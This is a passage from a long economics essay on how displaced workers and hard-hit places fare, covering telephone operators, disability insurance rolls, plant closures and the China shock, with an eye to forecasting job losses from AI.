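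Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, published a newer estimate in a research note in April 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* that the economists followed more than 20,000 people in long-running federal surveys, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations where technology had cut employment most. They then compared people who lost jobs in those occupations with other displaced workers and with people who never lost a job.

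Workers from the occupations hit by technology took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers, and their pay cut on reemployment was over 3% larger. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. They tended to move into more routine jobs that required less analysis and less interaction with people. In a recession, the gap in time unemployed between them and other displaced workers widened by about three weeks, and the gap in the risk of leaving the labor force widened by 5 points.

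In the Goldman study, younger, college-educated and urban workers had cumulative losses about half as large as those of other workers, because they changed occupations more easily. Jacobson and colleagues had found that age made little difference, but all the workers they studied had been with their employer for a long time, so even the younger ones had a lot to lose. The Goldman result describes young people who lost a job, so it offers little reassurance about graduates who can't get a first one.

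Workers who took vocational or technical training within three years of losing a job had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the decade and were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. Some of that difference may exist because people who enroll are probably more determined or better placed to begin with.

In *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment*, Wallace cites a separate Goldman estimate that AI could displace 6% to 7% of US workers, or about 11 million people, over a decade. Spread evenly, that is 1.1 million a year. The official survey found 7.4 million displaced workers over three years, or about 2.5 million a year, so AI would raise the current rate by a little under half.

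Experienced workers can do badly even in a growing occupation. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to separate technology that replaces labor from technology that assists it. Labor-replacing technology predicted lower earnings and more job loss for all workers. Technology that assists labor raised employment and total pay in an occupation, but it predicted losses for workers already there, mainly the older or highly paid ones.

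### Telephone operators

The clearest historical case of automated office work is the telephone switchboard. Early operators connected each call by plugging wires into a board. By 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operator was one of the most common jobs for young women. Dial telephones then let callers make their own connections. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies the effects of this change in about 2,800 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched to dial by 1940.

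AT&T converted most of these cities in a single step, and the dates varied from city to city. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for population. The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% after a switch.

Feigenbaum and Gross tracked the women who lost these jobs to the next census, ten years later. Many had married and changed their names by then, so they used family trees from a genealogy website to link the records. They then compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that didn't, and compared both groups with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods.

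The older operators were the most likely to leave work. Among those over 25, the switch to dial cut the chance of still being an operator a decade later by 12 to 14 percentage points, and the chance of having any job by about 7 points. So of the older women who lost an operator's job they would otherwise have kept, roughly half were not working at the next census. Effects on younger women's employment were smaller and less certain, partly because many of them would have left work anyway.

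Many operators who stayed in work moved to lower-paying occupations. Those who still had a job ten years later were about 10 percentage points more likely to have made such a move if their city had switched. Typical pay in the occupations they held was about 5% lower than it would otherwise have been. Few found switchboard jobs elsewhere, and some, mainly older operators, moved away.

An exit share of half is far above what the modern survey suggests for workers in their prime, and it would be a mistake to apply it directly to workers today. Women in the 1920s and 1930s faced strong expectations that they would not have long careers, and some of these women were looking for work during the Great Depression. A small survey from the time found results that look closer to modern ones. The US Women's Bureau traced 78 displaced operators in two cities, and 51 of them, or 65%, had jobs a year later,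 many after a period of unemployment and at lower pay.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Their overall employment rate did not measurably change. The share of working young women employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share working in restaurants rose by 0.8. Women aged 21 to 25 often got office jobs that paid about as well as operating a switchboard, but teenagers were more likely to end up in restaurant jobs, which paid less.

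The finding of no lost employment is uncertain, because operators had been such a small part of the age group that a fall in employment as large as the number of operator jobs lost would be within the margin of error. Growth in other occupations makes a fall that large less likely. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for the available workers, since most of the added secretaries worked in industries that had not employed them before. But recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Depression had cut demand.

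The country as a whole also had a long time to adjust. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how AT&T took nearly a century to automate its operators' work, although mechanical switching dated from the 1880s.

### The long decline of clerical work

Typing and secretarial work, which employed many of the women who might have become operators, later shrank too. The United States has lost millions of clerical and administrative jobs over the past few decades, yet nobody speaks of a "clerical shock". The economist David Autor explained why in a January 2026 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist. Clerical jobs were spread across many cities, so each place lost fairly few and no whole community collapsed at once. Autor expects AI's effects to be similarly spread out and therefore less painful than those of Chinese imports, which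 hit particular regions.

Autor's argument is persuasive about towns but weaker as evidence about the clerks. A typist in a city with plenty of other jobs may still have ended up in worse-paid work, which wouldn't have shown up in the local unemployment rate. The loss of clerical jobs is also harder to study than the loss of switchboard jobs, because it happened gradually and nearly everywhere, with no date on which one city changed and its neighbor didn't.

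The slow pace probably spared many clerks from displacement. If 5% of an occupation's workers retire or quit each year and employers need 2% fewer (invented figures), firms can shrink the occupation by hiring less, without laying anyone off. Autor notes that people seldom make large changes of occupation in mid-career, and that such shifts usually happen between generations. In that case, a slow decline mainly affects young people who would once have become clerks and must find other work.

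Office workers who lose a job have recently been no less likely than others to find work again. In January 2026, 69.2% of long-tenured workers displaced from sales and office occupations had found work again, compared with 65.3% of those displaced from management and professional jobs, a difference that was not statistically significant. The sales and office category includes shop staff as well as clerks, and these workers were looking for jobs while employers were still hiring for most other kinds of office work.

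## Disability rolls as a record of lost work

Some displaced workers never find another job and end up on disability benefits. Benefit records cover people for decades, so they can show lasting detachment that the Displaced Worker Survey can't, since it covers only the previous three years. But many people on the rolls would have stopped working because of their health, whatever happened to their employer. To find out how many claims come from lost jobs, economists have studied cases where jobs disappeared for reasons unrelated to workers' health.

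### Who qualifies for SSDI

The main US program is Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI). Employers and workers each pay 0.9% of earnings toward it, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Social Security Disability Insurance* (2026), and it pays benefits until full retirement age. A person generally needs 40 work credits, including 20 earned in the last ten years. Earning 40 credits takes at least ten years, but younger workers need fewer. Someone who stops working therefore loses coverage after about five years, and a graduate who has never been hired has no coverage.

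The law defines disability as being unable to do substantial work because of a condition that should last at least a year or end in death. "Substantial" means earning more than a set amount, $1,690 a month in 2026 for people who are not blind. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, set out the five steps that officials follow:

1. They refuse anyone who earns more than the limit.
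2. They refuse anyone whose condition is plainly minor or temporary.
3. They approve anyone with a condition severe enough to qualify by itself, regardless of age or education.
4. They refuse anyone who could still do one of their past jobs.
5. They approve the remaining applicants only if their health, age, education and skills rule out every other job in the national economy.

At the fifth step, examiners use a grid of rules that becomes more lenient at ages 45, 50 and 55. Nearly 60% of first-round approvals in 2005 and 2006 came at this step, so most people approved in that round qualified on their job prospects as well as their medical condition. Applicants are denied if suitable jobs exist, even if no employer would hire them.

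An impairment, an inability to work and a disability benefit are different things. A roofer and an accountant may have the same spinal damage, but only the roofer has to give up the job. If the roofer is 57 and left school early, the program's medical-vocational grid may lead to an approval that a 40-year-old roofer would not get. Some people who can't work never apply, or lack the work credits to qualify. Others apply and are refused. Only about half of the applicants whom the program ultimately refused had more than trivial earnings three years after the first decision.

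Few people leave the rolls. Of those who left in 2009, 54% had reached retirement age and 35% had died. Only 8% no longer qualified, mostly because they were earning too much. Beneficiaries can try out a job for nine months and keep their full benefit for three more, but after that they lose the whole payment in any month they earn even slightly more than the limit. Many are also too ill to work, or have been away from work so long that employers have little interest in them.

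### What the benefit is worth after a job loss

SSDI replaces a larger share of low pay than of high pay. For someone who becomes eligible in 2026, the monthly benefit is 90% of the first $1,286 of average past monthly earnings, 32% of the part between $1,286 and $7,749, and 15% of anything above that. The table applies this formula to two hypothetical workers.

| | Low earner | High earner |
|---|---|---|
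| Average past earnings per month | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Monthly benefit | $1,386 | $3,263 |
| Benefit as a share of old pay | 69% | 41% |
| Benefit as a share of a new job paying 25% less | 92% | 54% |

Neither worker has much financial reason to apply for SSDI while still in the old job. Once that job is lost, the low earner would gain only about $114 a month, before tax and travel costs, by taking the new job instead of SSDI. SSDI also brings public health insurance after a waiting period, while a low-paid job may not come with health insurance.

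The standard account of how job loss leads to disability claims comes from Autor and Duggan's *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment* (2003). Many people work despite a health problem. If they lose their job, they compare the disability benefit with the wages they could earn elsewhere, minus the trouble of searching, and some of them apply. Economists call these people conditional applicants because they would not have applied if they had kept their job.

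Applying became more attractive after 1984 for two reasons. Congress loosened the screening that year, giving more weight to mental illness and to combinations of impairments. The benefit also rose automatically relative to low pay, because the formula's thresholds follow average wages across the economy, and low earners' wages fell behind that average in those years. For example, if average wages rise 10% and the low earner's pay stays at $2,000, more of that pay falls in the 90% band, and the benefit for a new applicant rises from 69% of pay to at least 73%.

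Between 1984 and 2001, the share of non-elderly adults on SSDI rose by 60%, although health was improving. Duggan and Autor estimate that weaker demand for less-skilled workers, looser screening and higher replacement rates together doubled the likelihood that a displaced high-school dropout would leave the labor force. They also estimate that this lowered the measured unemployment rate by half a percentage point, since people waiting for a disability decision seldom look for work.

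### Coal counties and Norwegian firms

The coal boom of the 1970s and collapse of the 1980s provided an early test, because their causes had nothing to do with the health of people in coal counties. *The Impact of Economic Conditions on Participation in Disability Programs* (Black, Daniel and Sanders, 2002) found that a 10% fall in a county's earnings raised SSDI payments by 3% to 4%. Payments from Supplemental Security Income, the program for disabled people with low incomes and few assets, rose by 4% to 7%. Lasting changes in the local economy had a much larger effect than brief ones. That makes sense, because applicants have to give up most paid work for months without knowing the outcome, which is hardly worthwhile if the mine may soon reopen.

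County totals can't show whether the new claimants were the people who had lost jobs. Mining also injures workers, so coal counties probably had an unusually high number of people with conditions that could qualify them for disability benefits.

Norwegian records link each worker to an employer and to any later benefits. Rege, Telle and Votruba (2005), in *The Effect of Plant Downsizing on Disability Pension Utilization*, studied nearly 500,000 people aged 30 to 60 who worked full time in 1993. Those whose workplace closed over the next five years were 27.9% more likely to be drawing a disability pension in 1999 than similar workers at workplaces that did not shrink. The two groups had been equally likely to draw sick pay in 1992, so the difference does not seem to come from poorer health beforehand. The 2009 journal version, which used slightly later years and included any workplace that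 shrank by more than 60%, found an increase of 24%.

Both figures are probably too low. A workplace can vanish from an employment register because its owner merged or reorganized it, without anyone losing a job. *Job loss and disability insurance* (Bratsberg, Fevang and Røed, 2013) avoids this problem by using bankruptcy court records. It also allows for the many workers in the comparison group who lost their jobs too. It estimates that losing a job raised a man's chance of entering permanent disability within six years by 2.6 percentage points, more than doubling it. A woman's chance rose by 1.6 points, an increase of about half. If these effects apply to every kind of job loss, an assumption the paper calls "admittedly questionable", job loss explains 28% of men's new permanent claims and 13% of women's.

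Four years after the starting date, job loss had raised the chance of being outside the labor force by 9.0 percentage points for men and 12.1 for women. Disability pensions accounted for only a small part of these exits, so disability rolls alone would leave out most of this detachment, especially among women.

Some of the new claims reflect real damage to health. In the bankruptcy study, job loss raised men's death rate over six years by 34%, but there was no sign of worse health among women. Rege and colleagues found that claimants from shrinking workplaces were more likely than other claimants to have a mental disorder as their diagnosis. This may be because of stress, or because such conditions are easier to exaggerate. A count of claims can't separate people whom job loss made ill from people who were already ill but had managed to keep working.

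### How much the benefit itself discourages work

People on SSDI differ in health and work history from people the program refused, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the program's effect. Maestas and colleagues instead used differences between examiners. A computer sent most applications to the next examiner in line, and some examiners approved many more people than others did, so similar applicants got different decisions by chance. The data covered more than 2 million applications from 2005 and 2006, and about 8,700 examiners.

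For 23% of applicants, the final outcome depended on which examiner they got. In this group, receiving benefits lowered the employment rate two years later by 28 percentage points and average annual earnings by $3,781. The effect on employment ranged from zero for people with the most severe impairments to 50 points for those with the mildest. An independent study by Eric French and Jae Song compared stricter and more lenient appeal judges and found an effect of 26 points.

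Of every 100 applicants, about 23 were borderline cases, and about 6 of those 23 would have had a job two years later if benefits had not been available. That supports Abraham and Kearney's view that disability programs explain only a small part of the fall in employment. The earnings figure also suggests that few of these people could have earned close to their old pay.

### Why US rolls rose and then fell

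The number of disabled workers on SSDI fell 21%, from a peak of about 8.95 million in 2014 to 7.07 million by March 2026, according to figures in *SSDI in Freefall* (Gelman, 2026).

The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Disability Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) gives three main reasons for the rise in the disability rolls between 1990 and 2013, after adjusting for age and sex. Beneficiaries lived longer, new claimants were younger and so could stay on the rolls longer, and women's rate of new awards caught up with men's. In the unadjusted count, baby boomers reaching their fifties also contributed. The 2007–2009 recession pushed the rate of new awards in 2010 to its highest level since 1975.

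The award rate fell steeply after 2010, reached a record low in 2022 and has risen a little since. The agency attributes the decline to a strong job market, better access to health care, less demanding jobs and employers more willing to accommodate an impairment. Jon Gelman, a workers' compensation lawyer, blames tighter eligibility standards. Applications also fell, so stricter decisions can't be the whole explanation, though people may apply less if they expect a refusal or a long wait.

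The program's trustees were slow to believe the decline would last. Until 2018 they assumed that in the long run 5.4 of every 1,000 insured workers would join the rolls each year. They have since lowered the assumption to 4.6, but the average for 2016 to 2025 was only 3.6. In 2012 they expected the disability trust fund to run out by 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026) reports that, after a temporary transfer of tax revenue and a decade of low claims, the trustees now project that its balance will stay positive for 75 years.

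The disability rolls have fallen, but men's detachment from the labor force has not fallen to match. After adjusting for age, the share of insured men on SSDI is the lowest since 1984, yet about 11% of prime-age men are outside the labor force, compared with roughly 6% in the 1980s. Using the rolls to measure men's detachment would wrongly suggest that it had returned to its level of 40 years earlier.

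### Why British claims went the other way

In Britain, claims for health-related benefits have grown quickly since the pandemic. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London research group, counted about 2.8 million working-age people in England and Wales on these benefits in 2019 and about 4 million in 2024. Mental health conditions account for much of the increase.

Unemployment was low for most of that period, so job loss is not an obvious cause. Researchers still disagree about how much of the growth reflects worse health and how much reflects the benefit system. Out-of-work claimants with a serious health condition have received far more than other unemployed claimants, which gives unemployed people with health problems a reason to claim on health grounds.

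Unlike the SSDI rolls, the British total also includes a benefit for the extra costs of disability, which people can receive while working. Neither this benefit nor the main means-tested one for people too ill to work requires a work history, so a young person who has never had a job can appear in the British figures but not in SSDI's. If AI harms people mainly by keeping them from getting a first job, the effect is more likely to show up in British data, though it would be hard to distinguish from the other causes of rising claims.

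### Would displaced office workers claim?

In Norway, a closure raised the share of office workers (those in finance, insurance, real estate and business services) on a disability pension by 0.65 percentage points, about half the 1.35-point rise in manufacturing. Rege and colleagues treat the office result as no significant effect, and the true figure could well be zero. But office workers were also much less likely to draw a disability pension in the first place (2.7% against 4.9%). Relative to those averages, the increase was about a quarter in both groups, so the result doesn't prove that closures have no effect on office workers.

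Age and education made a clearer difference. Among workers in their fifties, a closure added 3.8 points for those with less schooling and 1.7 points for those with more. For workers in their thirties, it added only 0.3 points. High earners are normally much less likely than low earners to claim. But Bratsberg and colleagues found that this difference disappeared among workers whose firms went bankrupt, so high earners may normally claim less mainly because they have jobs worth keeping.

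AI is more likely to make firms cut staff than to close them, and staff cuts could lead to more disability claims than closures would. In the Norwegian data, workplaces that shed 65% to 95% of their workers produced more than twice as many extra disability claims as those that closed. This may be because other employers assume that a shrinking firm kept its best people. In finance and business services, however, the estimated effect of these deep cuts was small and again not statistically significant.

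An American office worker would find it harder to qualify for disability benefits than a Norwegian one. Norwegian officials may consider an applicant's employment opportunities. Suppose that Dana, the displaced claims processor, has a bad back but can still sit at a desk. At the fourth step of the SSDI evaluation, an examiner would refuse Dana for being able to do the old job, even if insurers no longer hired anyone to do it. The US Supreme Court upheld this rule in 2003, in the case of an elevator operator whose job had disappeared. Dana would have the best chance of qualifying with a condition that also rules out desk work, such as severe depression.

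The rule is less of an obstacle for people who have since changed occupations. In 2024 the Social Security Administration began considering only jobs from the past five years, rather than 15. At the fourth step, a clerk who moves to a warehouse job and hurts their back there six years later no longer has to show that they can't do clerical work, although an examiner could still point to other desk jobs at the fifth step.

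Whether Dana would gain from SSDI depends on the next job. If Dana's past earnings averaged $4,500 a month, the benefit would be about $2,186, or 49% of the old pay. That is a poor substitute for another insurance job, but it is 78% of the pay from a shop job at $2,800 a month. For a 35-year-old programmer who earned $10,000 a month, the benefit would replace only 36% of past pay, and the programmer could lose three decades of earnings. The most likely claimants among displaced office workers are therefore people over 50 with modest pay, an existing health problem and no prospect of similar work.

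AI could also increase claims among people who never worked in an office. When an examiner refuses a roofer with a bad back at the fifth step, the reason is often that the roofer could do a simple desk job. If AI eliminates enough of those jobs, and the agency updates its list of occupations to match, more manual workers would qualify.

Even large-scale displacement might barely change the total number of people on the disability rolls. If 11 million Americans lost their jobs to AI over a decade, as in the Goldman Sachs estimate, and entered disability at the rate of displaced Norwegian men, the rolls would gain about 286,000 people. That is 4% of the current total, spread over more than ten years. Between 2014 and 2026, the rolls fell by more than six times that number for other reasons.

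### Delays and rule changes

Disability awards also lag far behind job loss. In 2006 a first decision took 131 days on average, and a case that went to an appeal judge took a total of 811 days. About a third of applicants were approved at the first decision, and just under two-thirds were approved eventually. At that speed, someone who lost a job in January 2027, searched for a year, then applied and was approved by a judge would join the rolls in the spring of 2030. Applications are a much earlier sign of job loss than awards, though the number of applications also depends on how people expect the agency to treat them.

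Rule changes can hide the effect of a weak economy on the disability rolls or produce a similar one. The deep recession of 1981–1982 produced no surge in awards, apparently because Congress had tightened reviews in 1980. Removals from the rolls spiked in 1997, when drug addiction and alcoholism stopped counting as grounds for benefits. In 2025, while the agency was clearing a backlog of medical reviews, about 19 of every 1,000 beneficiaries left the rolls because they had recovered or returned to work, compared with the 11 the agency expects in the long run.

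Disability awards will be especially hard to interpret over the next few years. The trustees expect them to rise to a temporary peak in 2029, as people who would normally have joined the rolls earlier finally do so. If AI displaces many workers over the same period, the resulting awards will add to this rise, and a forecaster should attribute to AI only the increase beyond what the trustees projected.

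## What happened to places that lost their industry

A factory closure affects many people who never worked there. Suppliers lose orders, shops lose customers, and young people lose the jobs they expected to get. Economists have therefore studied whole local economies after their main industry shrank, as well as the workers who lost their jobs. The most studied case is the China shock, the surge in Chinese manufactured imports after 1990.

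### How economists measure a place's exposure

Chinese imports grew much faster in some industries than in others, and those industries clustered in particular places. The shift-share design uses both facts. For each industry, it multiplies the industry's share of local jobs by the national growth in Chinese imports of its goods, and then adds up the results:

exposure of place *i* = Σ*ⱼ* (share of place *i*'s jobs in industry *j*) × (national import shock to industry *j*)

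The job shares come from a year before the shock. The import shock for each industry is the rise in imports of its goods from China, as a percentage of everything Americans bought from that industry in a base year.

The table shows two invented towns. Imports rise by 20 points in furniture and by 1 point in food processing.

| | Furniture town | Food town |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs in furniture | 25% | 5% |
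| Share of jobs in food processing | 5% | 25% |
| Exposure | 0.25 × 20 + 0.05 × 1 = 5.05 | 0.05 × 20 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25 |
| Change in the share of adults with a job | −5.0 points | −1.2 points |

Both towns have 30% of their jobs in manufacturing, so they differ only in what they make. The furniture town's exposure is 3.8 points higher and its employment fell 3.8 points more, so each extra point of exposure lowered employment by one point. Real studies make the same comparison across hundreds of industries and about 720 commuting zones (groups of counties that share a labor market), and adjust for other local differences.

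Imports can also rise because Americans want more furniture or because US furniture makers are failing for some other reason. To isolate China's part, researchers use China's sales to eight other rich countries, such as Germany, Japan and Australia, to predict how much each US industry's imports grew. If Chinese furniture sales rose in those countries too, the cause was probably in China.

*Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2018) shows that such estimates measure cause and effect when there are many industry shocks and those shocks are as good as random. With only two industries, as in the example, a slump in home building that hurt furniture makers would look like an effect of Chinese imports.

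### Lost factory jobs became lost employment

The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson made the design famous in *The China Syndrome* (2013), which covers 1990 to 2007. They measured exposure in dollars of imports per local worker because $1 million of imports matters more in a place with 50,000 workers than in one with 500,000, as AEI's *You Autor Know* explains.

For each extra $1,000 per worker, the share of working-age adults with a manufacturing job fell by 0.60 percentage points. The share employed in other industries fell by another 0.18 points, though that decline could be due to chance. Of the total loss of 0.77 points, 0.22 appeared as higher unemployment and 0.55, or about 70%, as higher nonparticipation, which the local unemployment rate does not capture.

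The rapid rise in China's share of world manufacturing exports ended around 2010, so researchers could check whether the hardest-hit places then recovered. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, followed these places to 2019 and found almost no recovery in employment rates. They estimate that in a place with average exposure, Chinese imports cut the share of working-age adults employed in manufacturing by about 1.5 percentage points, over half of the actual decline. The resulting fall in the overall employment rate was about 86% as large (97% in counts of jobs and 74% in household surveys). In both sets of data, other local industries absorbed less than half of the loss.

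Government payments per person rose more in exposed places, but they replaced little of the lost income. Most of the increase came from Social Security and Medicare, which people generally receive after they retire or qualify as disabled. Aid for poor households hardly changed. Public support therefore went mainly to people who had left the labor force, as it did after coal's decline.

### Why so few people left

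In standard economic models, workers who lose jobs in one place move to another, which spreads the damage thinly across the country. In the 2021 study, Autor and colleagues found clear population losses only among US-born adults aged 25 to 39 and among immigrants. Over 19 years, population growth among people aged 25 to 39 was about 4 percentage points lower in a place at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. For adults over 40, the difference was close to zero.

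Population counts can't show whether residents left or newcomers stayed away. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, linked payroll records to census data and followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019. They compared places with average exposure to places one standard deviation more exposed. By 2019, the number of workers who had left for a job elsewhere was lower in the more exposed places, by 0.29% of the initial working-age population. The number arriving from other areas was lower by twice as much, 0.58%.

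Several things could have kept people in place. Moving costs money, which people have less of after a layoff, and it takes them away from relatives who can offer child care or a spare room. Falling house prices make it cheaper for renters to stay and harder for owners to sell. A laid-off furniture worker might also have looked at other furniture towns and found that they were losing jobs too.

The 2025 data can't show which of these mattered most, but they narrow the choice. White workers account for the entire fall in moves to other areas, while moves by Black, Hispanic and other workers, taken together, rose. A shortage of better places to go would have affected everyone, so it can't be the whole explanation. Home ownership fits the pattern better, since white workers are more likely to own their homes, but nobody has tested that explanation here.

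### The new jobs went to different people

Exposed places eventually gained jobs. By 2010, growth outside manufacturing had made up for about 60% of the factory jobs lost. Autor and colleagues found that by 2019, a place one standard deviation more exposed than another had lost additional manufacturing jobs equal to 1.4% of its initial working-age population and gained additional jobs outside manufacturing equal to 3.5%. More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. Of the net gain in jobs, 62% was in the lowest-paid third and only 6% in the highest-paid third.

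Few of the new jobs went to former factory workers. Most went to people who had been under 18 in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first recorded US job. Women, Hispanic workers and college graduates gained the most. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, an essay published by the Washington research group Equitable Growth, describes the adjustment as "generational" and the original manufacturing workers as "largely frozen" in place.

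Because the population grew faster than the number of jobs, the employment rate in the more exposed place was still about 1 percentage point lower in 2019. That estimate is not statistically significant, though the 1.4-point gap in 2010 was. The jobs recovery is also uncertain. Exposed places gained population in the 2025 study but lost a little in the 2021 study. The 2021 study adjusts for more local characteristics, including education and the share of immigrants, which may explain the difference.

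Among people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000, those in more exposed places had an employment rate about 1 percentage point lower by 2010 than those in less exposed places, but most of this gap had closed by 2019. Workers in more exposed places were more likely to have moved into other local industries, and less likely to have jobs in manufacturing or in another area. Those who had earned little in 2000 did worst. Those with middling pay were more likely to fall into the bottom third of earners and less likely to rise into the top third.

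Two features of the study make the recovery look better than it was, so it conflicts less than it seems to with the bleak findings about displaced workers. First, the study counts everyone who had a manufacturing job in an exposed place, and most of them never lost a job to Chinese imports. A drop of 1 point across the whole group could be a large drop among those who did. Second, the study removes people when they turn 65. A machinist who was 52 in 2001 and never worked again after a layoff counts as not working until 2013 and then disappears from the data. By 2019 the comparison covers only people who were 45 or younger in 2000, which leaves out the older workers, who are the most likely to leave the labor force after losing a job.

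In the study, more than half of the long-run fall in manufacturing jobs came from young people who never entered manufacturing. Workers who left manufacturing and became jobless account for about a third of the fall in the first few years and almost none of it by 2019. These results weaken one common reading of the China shock, because they show that a lower employment rate in a factory town doesn't prove that its laid-off workers all left the labor force. Leaving the labor force was still a larger response than migration, because exposure to Chinese imports made workers less likely to move.

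### Robots, coal and the Great Recession

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo applied the shift-share design to automation in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They replaced import growth with the growth in robots per worker in each industry, so car-making areas in the Midwest had the highest exposure. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the local employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with places that had no exposure. Exposure to robots and exposure to Chinese imports are barely correlated across the country, so the robot estimates are unlikely to reflect the effect of Chinese imports.

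Germany installed many more robots per worker than the United States did, but the robots did not reduce total local employment there. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), found that robots reduced manufacturing employment between 1994 and 2014 but that new jobs in business services made up for the loss. Workers already in the factories were no more likely to lose their jobs, and many switched occupations while staying with the same employer. The whole loss in manufacturing came from hiring fewer young people. Trade also did less harm in Germany, because growing sales of cars and machinery to China created jobs that offset losses in regions competing with Chinese goods.

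The German case suggests that the number of people displaced depends on how employers respond as well as on the technology. It doesn't show what made the difference in Germany. Strong unions, apprenticeships and a booming export sector are all plausible explanations, and a forecaster can't assume that American employers would retrain their staff to the same extent.

US coal employment fell from 263,600 in 1979 to 80,400 in 2000. The 2021 study by Autor and colleagues found that employment rates in coal areas were still lower in 2006, 26 years after the decline began. Population fell noticeably only after about 25 years. The average effect across the country was tiny compared with that of Chinese imports, because few places mine coal.

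Britain's coal industry employed more than 200,000 people in the early 1980s, and most of those jobs were gone a decade later. *Labour Market Adjustment in Areas of Chronic Industrial Decline* (1996), by Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill, found that official unemployment among men in the coalfields reflected little of the loss. The largest adjustment was men leaving the labor force, and many of them described themselves as permanently sick. This result is especially useful because Britain has different benefits, different housing and much shorter distances to other jobs, yet again more men left the labor force than moved away.

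A recession is a different kind of shock, because it hits many industries at once and then ends. In *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession* (2019), Danny Yagan used tax records to track people by where they had lived in 2007, including those who later moved away. For each extra percentage point that local unemployment rose between 2007 and 2009, people were about 0.3 percentage points less likely to have a job in 2015, even though unemployment rates had largely recovered by then. The losses were largest among older and lower-paid people.

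Autor and colleagues used data on local jobs to extend the analysis of places to 2019, and found that roughly half of the initial effect on employment rates remained. But the hardest-hit places had boomed before the crash, often because of home building, and their populations grew quickly afterward. Part of the remaining gap may therefore reflect an unusually high starting point and an influx of new residents. In the same study, places that lost coal or factory jobs had no comparable population rebound, so their lower employment is a clearer sign of lasting damage.

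### The argument over the national total

The most serious objection to the China shock research is that it can't support some of the conclusions people have drawn from it. The shift-share design compares places with one another, so it can't detect anything that affects all of them equally. Suppose cheaper imports left families with more to spend, which raised employment by 1 point in both invented towns. The furniture town would then lose 4.0 points instead of 5.0, and the food town 0.2 instead of 1.2. The gap would still be 3.8 points, so the estimate would not change even though the country would be better off.

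In *The Real Story of the China Shock*, Heckman and the economist Hanming Fang object to claims that Chinese imports eliminated up to 2.4 million US jobs. They argue that service jobs in other regions balanced most of the local losses. They cite research that accounts for cheaper supplies and other wider effects and finds an average net employment gain of 1.27% in exposed regions between 2000 and 2007. Other economists who model the links between regions estimate national losses of several million jobs. These estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how workers, goods and spending move around the country, which the local data can't test directly.

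National effects can differ greatly from local ones. After allowing for trade between American regions, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, about half the local effect.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson accept that their estimates are relative. In *The China shock* (2016), they wrote that employment had fallen nationally in the industries exposed to imports, but that offsetting gains in other industries had "yet to materialize". In their 2021 study, they accept that trade with China probably brought the country a small overall gain in real income, but argue that many places lost income even after counting cheaper goods.

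A second objection is that many of the lost manufacturing jobs turned into service jobs. In *The China Shock Revisited*, Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) used confidential census records of nearly every private workplace outside farming. They found that gains in service jobs offset the manufacturing job losses on average between 1997 and 2007. About 40% of the manufacturing losses came from workplaces that stayed open but changed their main activity, for instance from making a product to designing or distributing it. After such a change, the statistics count all the workplace's employees as service workers, including any whose own jobs stayed the same.

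Bloom and colleagues trace their disagreement with Autor's team to how each measures exposure to imports. Bloom's team uses a newer industry classification, measures imports against the size of the domestic market, and avoids starting in 2000. They call none of these choices "necessarily right or wrong", so the average effect on local employment before 2007 must be less certain than either team's main result suggests.

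In the 2025 study, Autor and colleagues used worker records and found that people moving from manufacturing to services within the same area account for only 14% of the fall in manufacturing jobs caused by imports. The share would have been higher if most plants had changed activity and kept their staff. Firms may well have replaced factory jobs with office jobs, but they seem to have hired other people for most of them.

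A third objection is about timing. AEI's *Learning the Right Lessons from the China Shock* argues that the 2008 financial crisis made it much harder for workers to find new jobs, with up to six unemployed people for every opening. The crisis surely slowed the recovery, but it can't have caused most of the factory losses, because about 80% of the effect on manufacturing employment through 2019 was already visible by 2007.

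Chinese imports were the largest item in Abraham and Kearney's accounting of the decline in US employment, and their figure for imports applies a comparison between places to the whole country. If Heckman and Fang are right, the national figure could be much smaller or even zero, and the case that weak demand for labor caused most of the decline would lose its largest piece of evidence. The evidence on wages, and on robots after the national adjustment, would remain.

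The local findings don't depend on who is right in this argument. Heckman and Fang agree that exposed communities lost many factory jobs, that most displaced workers stayed where they were, and that those who lost good jobs often struggled. A new research job in Seattle may offset a lost furniture job in the national total, but it rarely goes to the furniture worker. A forecaster can therefore use these studies to estimate how unevenly harm will fall and how long it will last in the worst-hit places. It is much riskier to multiply a local estimate by national exposure to get a total number of lost jobs.

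### Places with more graduates adjusted better

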